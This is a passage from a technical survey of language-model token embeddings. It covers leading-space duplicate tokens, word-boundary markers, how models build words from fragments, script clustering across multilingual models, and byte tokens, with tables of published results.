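where I is the information about the next token that merging removes from the context. With random copies, I is zero, since knowing which copy occurred tells a model nothing. With real twins it is positive. After " he" a verb is likely, and after the "he" of "breathe" a new word is likely, but a model with one row for both has to work out from the rest of the sentence which one it has read.

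In the last column, the model still shares rows but adds one extra vector, the same for all words, to mark the less basic form. This undid most of the harm from sharing rows. For any single kind of merging, the result was statistically indistinguishable from separate rows, but never clearly better. The extra vector can record that a space was present, but not that the space affects "he" differently from "writing".

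These models had about 100 million parameters and were trained only on English, and a follow-up with a model three times larger tested only the artificial copies. Still, the merging results are good evidence that much of the distance between real twins is useful to the model.

### Marking where words begin and end

Merging the rows also hides where words begin. Land and Meister tried to share rows without losing this information. They put a special marker token (here •) on both sides of every word and delete single spaces between two markers, so "the cat" becomes •the••cat•. To recover the text, the decoder turns each pair of adjacent markers back into a space and removes the other markers. With this method, "the" is written as •the• whether it follows a space or a quotation mark.

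They tested several versions. The first marks only words, which leaves many spaces next to punctuation as separate pieces and reduces the amount of text per token by about 9%. Also marking punctuation and numbers, on the sides where they touch a space, brings the amount of text per token to within 1% of the ordinary tokenizer's. The last version also puts a code before capitalized words and writes them in lower case, so that "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can share an entry. Words with mixed capitals, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", stay as they are.

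For each version, they built one vocabulary with BPE and one with MinGram, which starts from a BPE vocabulary and searches for a set of entries that can encode text in few tokens. All the vocabularies were nearly identical in size. They then trained 298-million-parameter models on English, Russian and Korean text, using three random seeds for each combination of vocabulary and language. The training files came in the same order for all models with the same language and seed.

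Loss per token would be misleading here, since a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to predict. Land and Meister therefore report *bits per byte*, which is the total loss on a text in bits divided by the text's length in UTF-8 bytes. The first row below gives the ordinary tokenizer's result, and the others give the average change from it, with negative changes being improvements.

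| Tokenizer | English, BPE | English, MinGram | Russian, BPE | Russian, MinGram | Korean, BPE | Korean, MinGram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading spaces | 0.8853 | 0.8837 | 0.5503 | 0.5492 | 0.8543 | 0.8477 |
| Markers on words | −0.0085 | −0.0074 | −0.0071 | −0.0058 | +0.0003 | +0.0027 |
| Also on punctuation and numbers | −0.0053 | −0.0032 | −0.0068 | −0.0066 | +0.0003 | +0.0023 |
| Also capital codes | −0.0060 | −0.0077 | −0.0081 | −0.0093 | +0.0003 | +0.0021 |

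Every version helped in English and Russian, with statistically significant improvements of 0.4% to 1.7%. None of the differences in Korean were statistically significant. Better compression can't explain the gains, because the words-only version had the worst compression and still gave the best English result with BPE.

If duplicate rows were harmful in themselves, removing them should have helped Korean most, because almost 39% of the entries in its ordinary vocabulary had a duplicate, about twice the share in Russian. The Korean result therefore shows that the share of duplicates in a vocabulary is a poor guide to how much they harm the model.

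Land and Meister leave the reason open. The Korean and Russian models learned from the same kind of web text, so the choice of data is an unlikely explanation. In Korean, tokens that differ only by a leading space may more often have different functions. Korean attaches particles to nouns, and the syllable 이, for example, can mean "this" after a space but marks the subject at the end of a noun. Such tokens share only their spelling, so removing the space would bring little benefit. This explanation would need its own test, and a very small benefit could also have gone unnoticed with three seeds.

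The markers also don't remove all duplication. A fragment can still have up to four entries, depending on whether it has a marker on its left, its right, both sides or neither. For example, "ing" at the end of a word is a different token from "ing" in the middle. Land and Meister consider this arguably desirable, because fragments in different positions often have different meanings. The pronoun "he" becomes •he•, while the end of "breathe" would be he•. Markers help where simple merging did harm, perhaps because they combine the forms of a whole word without combining every piece that has the same spelling.

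It also makes the gains in English and Russian harder to interpret. They might come from the shared rows, or from the explicit information about where a word ends, which a leading space doesn't give. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, describe a side effect of that missing information. GPT-2 splits " matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the probability of the word is

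P(" matron") = P(" mat") × P("ron" after " mat")

The probability of "matron" can never be higher than P(" mat"), even after "I was a", where "matron" makes much more sense than "mat". The probabilities of all possible words can even add up to more than one, because P(" mat") includes the probability of every longer word that begins with that token. Oh and Schuler correct P(" mat") by multiplying it by the probability that a space follows " mat" and dividing it by the probability that a space came before it.

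The same ambiguity affects the output row of " mat", which has to produce a high score both when the next word is "mat" and when it is a longer word that begins with "mat". With boundary markers, the whole word (•mat•) and the start of a longer word (•mat) would be separate entries. Some word-initial tokens, such as " carboh" and " ridic", are used only to start longer words. Robinson and colleagues label these two GPT-2 tokens "Must start a word".

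### How a model turns fragments into words

The embedding table rows compared so far are only the model's starting point. Each layer changes the vector at every position, and the result is called a *hidden state*. Within a layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. A model could use these steps to undo some of the effects of tokenization.

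Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which is related to north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) asked what the hidden state at the last of these tokens contains. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the current token, or one a few places earlier, from a hidden state. They thought they might find some record of "Star" at the end of a name such as "Star Wars".

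Instead, the probes became much worse within the first layers at identifying both the earlier tokens and the last token. The researchers call this *token erasure*. In both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, it happened at the last token of names and of ordinary words made of several tokens, but not at other tokens. They suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole, as if it had an *implicit vocabulary* of words and phrases beyond the one in its tokenizer.

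To list this vocabulary, they scored every sequence of tokens by how much the probes' confidence in the correct tokens fell between layer 1 and layer 9. A fall raises a sequence's score if the erased token is inside the sequence and lowers it if the token is outside. In "Cal", "g", "ary", the pair "g", "ary" scores lower if the probes can no longer recover "Cal" from the state at "g", because this suggests that the word started earlier. The method found plausible items such as "dramatic" and "silences", but it missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the text. On Wikipedia, 45% of the sequences it found for Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama 3. Erasure seems to be a real pattern on average, but a poor way to identify individual words.

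A failed probe doesn't prove that a word has replaced its pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) looked for the word directly. It split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", then compared the hidden state at the last piece with every row of the input table. In Llama 2 7B, the closest row was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases at the best layer, about halfway through the model, and for 93% of the words in at least one layer.

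Words without a token of their own have no row to compare the hidden state with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. The model wrote out the complete word up to 64% of the time with states from early layers, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 23% of the words, it failed with the states from every layer.

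More recently, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the steps in detail. They also split single-token words into pieces, and measured how well the model recovered each word by the similarity between the final piece's hidden state and the intact word's near the end of the model. Llama 2 7B recovers "poor" well from "po" and "or", with a similarity of 0.91, but "error" badly from "err" and "or", at 0.48. Both splits end in "or", so the difference must come from the first piece.

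They then ran the model on "err" + "or" but replaced the output of one attention step at "or" with the output from the "po" + "or" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, doing this in the second layer moved the result, on average, more than halfway towards the other word. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", replacing the attention output had almost no effect, but replacing the feed-forward output in the same layer moved the result just as far. Attention thus seems to bring in a signal from the earlier piece, which the feed-forward network combines with the current piece.

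The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they tested. The steps took one to five layers in models that use rotary position encoding, a method of representing the distance between tokens, and five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

Some of the failures arise because mid-word tokens can also begin a word after punctuation. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into " ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions for the next token hardly changed, but when they split it into " advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

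*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) adds that models tend to assemble the beginning of a word before the whole word. Fragments such as prefixes may therefore also have their own representations inside the model.

A fragment's embedding therefore only has to give the first few layers enough information to identify the word, and doesn't need to resemble anything meaningful. It wouldn't be surprising if "astern" had strange neighbours, and they wouldn't show much about how well the model represents "northeastern". But the evidence for this is limited to words that also exist as a single token, because Busigin and Pinter's method needs that token for comparison. It can't show whether rare words and names go through the same steps.

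### When a space changes the output

Even if the early layers remove most differences between the versions of a token with and without a leading space, the model still has to choose between them when it writes. Hamilton and Mimno tested whether this choice affects the quality of answers. They had eight models rate pairs of texts, for instance by similarity, and used software to restrict the answers to certain tokens. Allowing " 1" to " 5" instead of "1" to "5" can change the rating, even though the answers look the same to a reader. For the words "train" and "underground", Llama 3.1 8B gave different scores in the two formats.

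Across all tasks, formats with a leading space improved performance by 5% to 10%. Phi's performance hardly changed, and its tokenizer also had the smallest difference in frequency between tokens with and without the space. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models do better with tokens that appeared more often in training, but don't claim to have shown this. Starting the answer on a new line also helped, and adding a space then made little further difference. Words at the start of a line normally have no space before them, so the problem may be more that the token is unusual in its position than that it is badly trained.

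Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, looked for cases in which a model swaps one form for the other instead of changing the word. In news articles of 100 to 600 words, they bracketed a random 5% of the words (leaving out very common ones such as "the") and told the models to replace only those words. The test covered more than 11,000 replacements by open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

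They sorted the results into three groups: the word was replaced, it stayed the same with the same tokens, or it stayed the same with different tokens. They call the last group *phantom edits*. For example, a model might write " February" for "February", or write "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable" instead of as one token. Phantom edits occurred in every model family, and larger models did not consistently avoid them.

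Among the replacements in Gemma 3 4B that were phantom edits, 72.2% exchanged one single token for another. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of tokens that differ by a space. Across words of any length, about 78% of phantom edits kept the same number of tokens, 19.7% used more and 2.3% used fewer.

The researchers conclude that the models treat the two forms as different words, and so treat switching between them as a real replacement. But the researchers' use of brackets may explain many cases more simply. In "[February]", the word follows a bracket, so the tokenizer uses the form without a space. If a model copies the word without the brackets, the correct token becomes " February". The model has failed to replace the word, as in the second group, but the change of token puts the case in the third.

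Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits. The share of phantom edits then fell to between 0% and 5%, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. They take this as evidence that the models could have found real replacements. But blocking those tokens would also stop a model from copying the word, so the result fits both explanations. Asking the models to copy the same articles without the brackets, and without replacing any words, would show how many of the token changes come from the brackets alone.

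## Do tokens from different writing systems form separate groups, and does the separation reflect meaning?

Embedding tables reflect both what tokens mean and where they occur, and the balance differs a great deal even between models of similar size. For example, "water", "вода" and "물" mean the same thing in English, Russian and Korean but share no characters. Their vectors would be close together if a table reflected only meaning, but each would be near other tokens in its own script if the table reflected only where tokens occur.

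### Why a table might divide by script

Most tokens contain letters from only one script, because people rarely change scripts in the middle of a word. These tokens also appear mostly next to other tokens of the same script.

The update rule for output rows shows how this can draw a script's rows together. Early in training, the model gives too little probability to Hangul tokens in Korean text and too much to everything else. The final states in Korean text share a component, so the updates move all the Hangul rows in a similar direction and the Thai and Cyrillic rows in the opposite direction. Once the model has learned to expect Hangul in Korean text, it gives tokens from other scripts probabilities close to zero, so their rows hardly move there.

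Frequency can have a similar effect. If the training data include very little Georgian, nearly all Georgian tokens are rare, and they will share whatever norms and directions rare tokens have in that model. Some scripts have few whole-character tokens to compare, because the tokenizer splits most of their text into bytes.

The effects of script and language are harder to tell apart when a script matches a single language, as Hangul matches Korean. Easier cases include the Latin alphabet, which many languages use, Japanese, which combines three scripts, and Serbian, whose readers use both Latin and Cyrillic.

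### Two multilingual models with very different tables

Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, compared the input embeddings of Meta's XLM-RoBERTa-XL (3.5 billion parameters) and Google's mT5-XL (3.7 billion), each trained on about a hundred languages. They sorted tokens by the Unicode category of most of their characters, so "doesn't" counts as Latin despite the apostrophe. Numbers, punctuation and symbols have their own categories. Sorting by language would have been much less reliable, because a token such as "war" can be an English noun or a German verb.

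For each category, they trained a logistic regression to tell its tokens from an equal number of others, then tested it on tokens it had not seen. Logistic regression can only draw a flat boundary through the space, and guessing would be right half the time. The average accuracy was 99.2% for XLM-RoBERTa and 93.3% for mT5, so both embedding tables contain a lot of information about script.

The neighbourhoods differ far more between XLM-RoBERTa and mT5. Wen-Yi and Mimno found the 50 nearest neighbours of each token in a random 1% sample. These neighbours came from an average of 1.64 writing-system categories in XLM-RoBERTa and 7.61 in mT5. In XLM-RoBERTa, the neighbours of "Nike" include Adidas, Sony, Samsung and Toyota, all in Latin letters. In mT5, they include Adidas and Reebok, but also "Nike" in Japanese, Arabic and Korean. The mT5 neighbours are often translations, although neither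 model was trained on translated sentence pairs.

A flat boundary can separate scripts well even in a table where translations are neighbours. A toy example shows how, using vectors of three numbers in which the first two represent meaning and the third represents script.

| Token | Small script difference | Large script difference |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (10, 0, 1) | (10, 0, 20) |
| "cat" | (0, 10, 1) | (0, 10, 20) |
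| "собака" (dog) | (10, 0, −1) | (10, 0, −20) |
| "кошка" (cat) | (0, 10, −1) | (0, 10, −20) |

In both columns, the sign of the third number identifies the script perfectly. In the first, "dog" is 2 units from "собака" and about 14 from "cat", so its nearest neighbour is its translation. In the second, "собака" is 40 units away, and the nearest neighbour is "cat". Both columns represent the meanings equally well. The classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much of the distance between tokens comes from script. Even when script clusters dominate a plot, words could still align well with their translations in the remaining directions.

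XLM-RoBERTa and mT5 have many tokens in common, including a large share of their non-Latin ones, and Wen-Yi and Mimno plot only these. In XLM-RoBERTa, tokens from different scripts form isolated clusters, while in mT5 they overlap. Being in Thai or Cyrillic is therefore not enough to put a token in a separate cluster, so something about the model or its training must also matter.

The Japanese tokens in mT5 help to separate the effect of script from that of language. Katakana tokens, which Japanese uses mainly for foreign words, have neighbours in many scripts, most often Latin. Hiragana tokens, used more for native words and grammar, have neighbours mostly in Hiragana and Chinese characters. Both scripts occur in the same Japanese texts, so language does not explain the difference. It probably arises because a borrowed word such as アメリカ ("America") has close equivalents in many languages,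 while a grammatical ending does not. Token frequency does not seem to explain the variety of neighbours either, since Wen-Yi and Mimno found no sign that more common tokens had more varied neighbours.

### What could make the two models differ?

Wen-Yi and Mimno say they cannot identify the cause, because the models differ in design, training task and data. Random starting values probably do not explain XLM-RoBERTa's layout, because two sizes of the model share about 60 of each token's 100 nearest neighbours. The mT5 models share only 20 to 30.

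Weight tying may be one cause of the difference between the models, since XLM-RoBERTa uses the same matrix for input and output and mT5 uses separate ones. When a model fills a gap in an English sentence, "вода" (Russian for "water") is as wrong as any unrelated word, so the row that predicts it needs a strong script component to keep its score low. An input row needs this less, because later layers can work out the language from the surrounding tokens. A simple first test would be to compare mT5's input and output matrices. If this explanation is right, the output rows should have far fewer neighbours in other scripts than the input rows.

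Some evidence suggests that output rows group by script. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* lists the 20 tokens that lie furthest along each of the main directions of a model's output matrix. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several of these lists consist mostly of Hangul characters with no obvious connection in meaning. The average cosine similarity within these Hangul groups is between 0.62 and 0.66, compared with 0.25 across the 30 leading directions. The paper also finds that the Hangul groups remain after Qwen's developers train the model further to follow instructions.

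Tokens can form a separate group even when they share a script and language with other tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the tightest group, with an average cosine of 0.88, consists of English words printed with the long s (ſ), a letter that went out of use around 1800, as in "myſelf". Modern spellings of the same words exist, so the common feature of these tokens is their source, scanned old books. Hangul tokens could likewise be close together because they come from the same part of the training data. In GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, the leading direction picks out punctuation and common English words, and Chinese characters appear only further down.

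### Unusually short and long vectors in GPT-OSS

Tokens from some scripts also attract attention because of their norms. OpenAI released the weights of its GPT-OSS models in 2025. These models use the same tokenizer as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so people have examined the GPT-OSS embeddings for clues about those closed models.

About 936 rows of the GPT-OSS embedding table have norms close to 2, while a typical row has a norm of about 100, judging by Shravan's figures for the centroid and average cosine of GPT-OSS-120B. These short rows have almost nothing to do with non-Latin scripts. More than 900 belong to reserved tokens, 13 to single bytes, and one to an unusual sequence of five bytes.

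Non-Latin tokens are more noticeable among the longer rows, although the longest belong to English tokens such as " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7) and "The" (233.2). Among tokens with characters outside basic English text, the longest have norms of about 195 to 214. Many of these look very strange, including pieces of Abkhaz words and whole Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites.

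The training data offer a partial explanation. Spam repeats the same phrases, so a tokenizer built on unfiltered web text can merge an entire advertisement into one token. If the developers then filter the model's training text, the token hardly ever occurs in it. GPT-OSS-120B's behaviour fits this account. Of 49 Chinese tokens with long vectors, it identified and translated 10 correctly in all four attempts and 26 in none. Across several GPT models, the tokens they could translate also tended to have more search results on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.45). GitHub hosts lists of phrases for spam filters to block, and the models may have learned the phrases from these, although the phrases may also be more common everywhere. Many of the English tokens are words that models use when reasoning about code, so late training on such tasks may have lengthened their vectors.

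The rows of the reserved tokens may have a norm of 2 because they kept their starting values, not because weight decay shrank them. Each row has 2,880 numbers, so a norm of 2 means a typical size of 0.037 per number, which is a plausible starting value. Weight decay should also have shrunk the rows of rare spam phrases, yet these are about twice as long as a typical row. OpenAI may have exempted the embeddings from weight decay, as developers often do. Nothing would then have shrunk the spam rows, and ordinary Adam can leave rare tokens with long vectors, as in Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's experiments.

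Those experiments used tied models, but GPT-OSS is untied. We can tell because *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* reports that the largest singular value of GPT-OSS's output matrix is 21.76. No row of a matrix can be longer than the matrix's largest singular value, so the rows longer than 200 must belong to a different matrix. Without OpenAI's training settings, we can't tell from the norms which account is right. The short rows look unused on either account, but a long row in this model doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the token well.

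### The same Serbian sentence in two scripts

Early layers can assemble fragments into words, and later layers could represent "вода" and "voda", the same Serbian word in Cyrillic and Latin letters, in similar ways. To test this, researchers need a way to compare what is active inside the model for each spelling.

One common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train separately to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few parts chosen from a long list:

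*h* ≈ *b* + a₁*d*₁ + a₂*d*₂ + a₃*d*₃ + …

Each direction *d* is called a feature, and its number *a* measures how strongly the feature is active. The list may contain tens of thousands of features, but training pushes most of the numbers to zero, so only a few dozen are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as airports or political leaders, and others respond to punctuation or to a particular language.

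The *Jaccard similarity* compares two sentences by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. If each sentence has 20 active features and they share 15, then 25 different features are active in total and the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) applied this to Serbian because its two alphabets correspond almost letter for letter. A program can convert text between them without changing the wording, but the tokenizer produces entirely different tokens for the words. The experiment used 30 sets of three short sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate produced the Cyrillic versions from English, and a program converted them to Latin. Karne ran both versions through five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and compared the features active at the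 last token of each sentence in three or four layers per model.

Averaged over all models and layers, the same Serbian sentence in the two scripts had a similarity of 0.58. An original in one script and its paraphrase in the other had a similarity of 0.47, and unrelated sentences in different scripts had 0.28. Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English had 0.19, so the models represent the two forms of Serbian somewhat similarly even when the meaning differs.

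The averages hide a large effect of model size:

| Pair of Serbian sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrases, both Latin | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrases, both Cyrillic | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrases, different scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
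| Unrelated, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The same sentence in two scripts scores only 0.08 higher than two unrelated sentences in the smallest model, but 0.44 higher in the largest. Karne concludes that changing the script alters the features less than paraphrasing does, but this is true only in models with at least 4 billion parameters. At 270 million, changing the script alters them more, and at 1 billion it alters them about as much as paraphrasing does.

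The comparison uses the last token of each sentence, which is normally a full stop. The full stop is the same character in both scripts, so the comparison may often start from identical tokens. That can't explain the whole result, because the unrelated sentences would have the same advantage. But using the last token means that the similarity describes the model's state after it has read the whole sentence, not how it represents each Serbian word along the way.

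A larger follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), avoids some of the weaknesses of the first experiment. It used 300 professionally translated sentences and every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Similarity was 0.73 between the same Serbian sentence in two scripts, 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 between a Serbian sentence and its Russian translation, both in Cyrillic. An English sentence and a paraphrased Russian translation, which differ in script, language and wording, still had a similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated English and Russian sentences.

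These numbers depend partly on the autoencoder. The follow-up used one with 16,384 features, compared with 65,536 in the first experiment. A version with about 262,000 features gave lower similarities throughout. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a different autoencoder, the average for script was 0.48. Script made less difference than language in both models, and that order is more informative than any single value.

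The two Serbian versions also differ in token count, because Gemma's tokenizer uses about 2.3 tokens per word for Cyrillic and 2.0 for Latin. Sentences whose two versions differed more in token count had slightly less similar features, but this difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in similarity.

### Romanizing eleven languages

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They studied *language-associated units*, the neurons and autoencoder features active mainly for one language or a few. If these units represent a language itself, they should respond to Hindi whether it is written in Latin letters or in its usual Devanagari script.

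To find them, the researchers measured how often each unit is active in each language, divided these rates by their sum so that they add up to one, and calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ Pₖ log Pₖ, summed over all languages *k*

Low entropy means the activity is concentrated in few languages. A neuron that is active on half of all Hindi tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of ten other languages has an entropy of 0.83. One equally active in all eleven has an entropy of 2.40. Verma and colleagues first removed neurons that were never active often enough in any language, then kept the 1% with the lowest entropy. They used a similar procedure for autoencoder features.

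They did this for Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, English and Spanish. They then romanized the texts (converted them to Latin letters) and selected the units again from scratch. One romanized version kept accents and similar marks, and another removed them. The main models were Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, with checks on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

The selected units changed almost completely when a language was written in Latin letters instead of its own script. The average Jaccard similarity between the two sets was about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi changed most of the units. The overlap between the units for romanized text and those for English was also close to zero. By comparison, shuffling the words in each sentence left an overlap of about 0.60.

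The change extended beyond the first layers, where some difference is inevitable because the tokens differ. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons peaked at about 0.3 around the ninth of 16 layers and then fell. The overlap for autoencoder features stayed low in every layer.

The models may simply have been unable to read the romanized text, so the researchers asked them to translate it into English and scored the results by their similarity to reference translations. Here are some of the scores for the two larger models.

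| Language | Llama 3 8B, own script | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, own script | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the models understand romanized text but process it with separate units. This is convincing for Russian, where translation quality hardly falls, but much less so for Japanese, where the models seem to understand very little. The conversion software may partly explain the Japanese result. Its general setting for Latin output gives Chinese characters their Mandarin pronunciation, even in Japanese text. If the researchers used that setting, much of the romanized Japanese would have been unreadable to people too.

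### Do the two findings contradict each other?

The experiments differ in almost everything except the question.

| | Karne's first Serbian experiment | Verma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units compared | All active features | Only units tied to one or a few languages |
| Where | Hidden state at the last token | Feed-forward part of each layer, at all tokens |
| Models | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Llama 3 and 3.2, Gemma 2, 1B to 9B |
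| Languages | Serbian | Eleven others |
| Text in Latin letters | Ordinary Serbian spelling | Produced by conversion software |

The most important difference is which features each study compares. Verma and colleagues' method leaves out features that are active equally often in every language, such as one that responds to rain, while Karne's comparison includes them. Suppose a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic activates 20 features, of which 16 relate to its content and four to its language and script. If the Latin version activates the same 16 and four different ones, the similarity of all active features is 16/24, or 0.67, close to what Karne found in the largest model. The similarity of the language-associated features is zero, so both studies' results can be true of the same model.

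Selecting the units again after romanization also lowers the overlap. A neuron that detects Devanagari counts as associated with Hindi and Marathi when each language is in its own script. Once all the texts are in Latin letters, it has nothing to detect, so it is no longer selected. A neuron that detects Latin letters is now active for every language, so its entropy is too high for it to be selected. The low overlap is still informative, because a neuron that responded to Hindi in any script could be selected both times, and few were. But the overlap only describes units that help a model tell languages apart, where one would expect script to matter most.

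The unnaturalness of romanized text may also contribute. Karne points out that models rarely see romanized versions of many languages, so romanization changes both the script and how natural the text is. Serbian, by contrast, has two scripts in everyday use. Unnatural text can't be the whole explanation, though, because the overlap in Verma and colleagues' experiment remained low even for languages that the models translated well from romanized text.

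A third group of experiments supports the idea that script and content are partly separate inside the model. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in their own scripts with the same sentences in Latin letters. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of the two versions. Adding this difference while the model was writing often changed the script of its answer but largely kept the content. For example, with the difference added, the model answered a Devanagari question about managing time with sensible advice in romanized Hindi.

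They also looked for the parts of the model that determine the script. Attention in each layer consists of several parallel units called heads. While the model processed a romanized Hindi prompt, the researchers replaced the output of individual heads with their output from the same prompt in Devanagari. Replacing five heads throughout the answer switched it to Devanagari for all 70 test prompts, while replacing five random heads never did. Heads they identified using Arabic could also change the script of Russian text, so this mechanism isn't specific to one language or alphabet.

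Gurgurov and colleagues found that the hidden states of the two versions become less similar in later layers, and that a simple classifier could hardly distinguish the scripts in Llama's early layers but did so almost perfectly later on. The early result is surprising because the two versions start from almost entirely different tokens, and the same kind of classifier was accurate in most layers of Cohere's Aya models. The classifier may have missed a difference that was already present in Llama's early layers. The fall in similarity is better evidence that the scripts separate later, and it fits the follow-up Serbian experiment, in which the shared features dropped sharply near the output. A model has to choose a script by the time it outputs the next token, even if the content is the same.

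Script still has some effect on how content is represented, however. In the follow-up, Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and a paraphrased Russian translation, and whose automatically written labels described a topic. These features should also respond to the same sentence in Serbian. In layer 16 of 62, they failed to respond at nearly the same rate in both scripts, 20.8% of cases in Latin and 21.3% in Cyrillic. In layer 53, they failed in 25.6% of cases in Latin and 34.6% in Cyrillic.

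Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic, since an estimated 70% of Serbian text online is in Latin letters. The gap would then be due to exposure rather than the script itself. However, the gap appears only in the later layers, where the model is preparing its output. If limited exposure had left the Cyrillic tokens with poor embeddings, the gap should already be visible in layer 16, so the problem probably doesn't lie in the embedding table.

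## What do the embeddings of byte tokens contain?

A tokenizer with a token for every byte can encode any text, because it can split any character without its own token into UTF-8 bytes. The same few byte tokens therefore appear in text from every script that the rest of the vocabulary covers poorly. Some byte tokens occur more often in training than almost any other token, while others never occur.

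### Three groups of bytes

The 128 values from 00 to 7F represent the ASCII characters: unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation, the space and control codes such as the tab. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003), which defines the encoding, states that these bytes never occur inside a longer character. Another 115 values occur only in characters of several bytes, where 51 (C2 to F4) begin a character and 64 (80 to BF) continue one.

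The other 13 values are C0, C1 and F5 to FF, which valid UTF-8 never contains. C0 and C1 could only begin two-byte versions of ASCII characters, which already have one-byte forms, and F5 to FF would begin characters outside Unicode's range.

How often a byte's token occurs also depends on the type of vocabulary.

| Bytes | Number | Byte-level BPE | Byte fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 to 7F | 128 | As ordinary letters, digits and punctuation | Mostly never, because the character has its own token |
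| 80 to BF, C2 to F4 | 115 | When merging leaves a byte on its own | When a character has no token |
| C0, C1, F5 to FF | 13 | Never | Never |

Duplicate ASCII tokens in a fallback vocabulary, such as Llama 2's separate token for byte 0x65 (the letter "e"), get no more training on their input rows than padding tokens do. A plot of byte tokens could therefore show a large group of untrained ASCII bytes in one model and none in another, even if both were trained on plenty of English. Firestone and colleagues list these duplicates as a source of glitch tokens, but ordinary text can't trigger them.

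The ASCII group has exceptions in byte-level vocabularies too. Land and Bartolo found that every control character in GPT-2 except the newline, including the tab, looked untrained. They suspect that OpenAI cleaned the training text differently from the text users later typed.

Some vocabularies also lack tokens for certain bytes. Three tokenizers in *TokEval* have gaps because the training program added only bytes that occurred in its English sample. StarCoder2's vocabulary omits the 13 bytes that can't occur in valid UTF-8, but also F1, which can. Land and Bartolo found that text containing F1 produces the end-of-text marker instead.

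### How often do byte tokens occur?

Zhang and colleagues turned Qwen3.8-27B into a model that reads only bytes by deleting every embedding row except those for the 256 byte tokens and some special symbols. The model handled ASCII text almost as well as before, and even its Chinese recovered after training on a few hundred million bytes. This made them want to know how much training the 256 rows had already received. Qwen's training data is not public, so they estimated this in two ways.

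The first was to count byte tokens in 540 MB of public text. The sample covered 33 languages and included websites, Wikipedia, code, mathematics and conversations. Single-byte tokens were common, from 13% of all tokens in Chinese web text to 36% in mathematics, but most were ASCII characters such as digits, which Qwen's tokenizer splits into one token each. High bytes were much rarer in most languages. The percentages below are their share of all tokens.

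| Text | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| English web | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Chinese web | 0.44 | 0.79 | 2.16 |
| Korean | 1.30 | 1.95 | 3.47 |
| Arabic | 0.21 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
| Thai | 0.063 | 13.4 | 0.29 |
| Georgian | 0.64 | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Amharic | 45.1 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

These differences come from the vocabularies. MiniMax's tokenizer often splits Thai into bytes but rarely does so with Arabic, while MiniCPM5's does the opposite. Russian has fewer high bytes than English in all three vocabularies, so a non-Latin script doesn't by itself lead to many of them.

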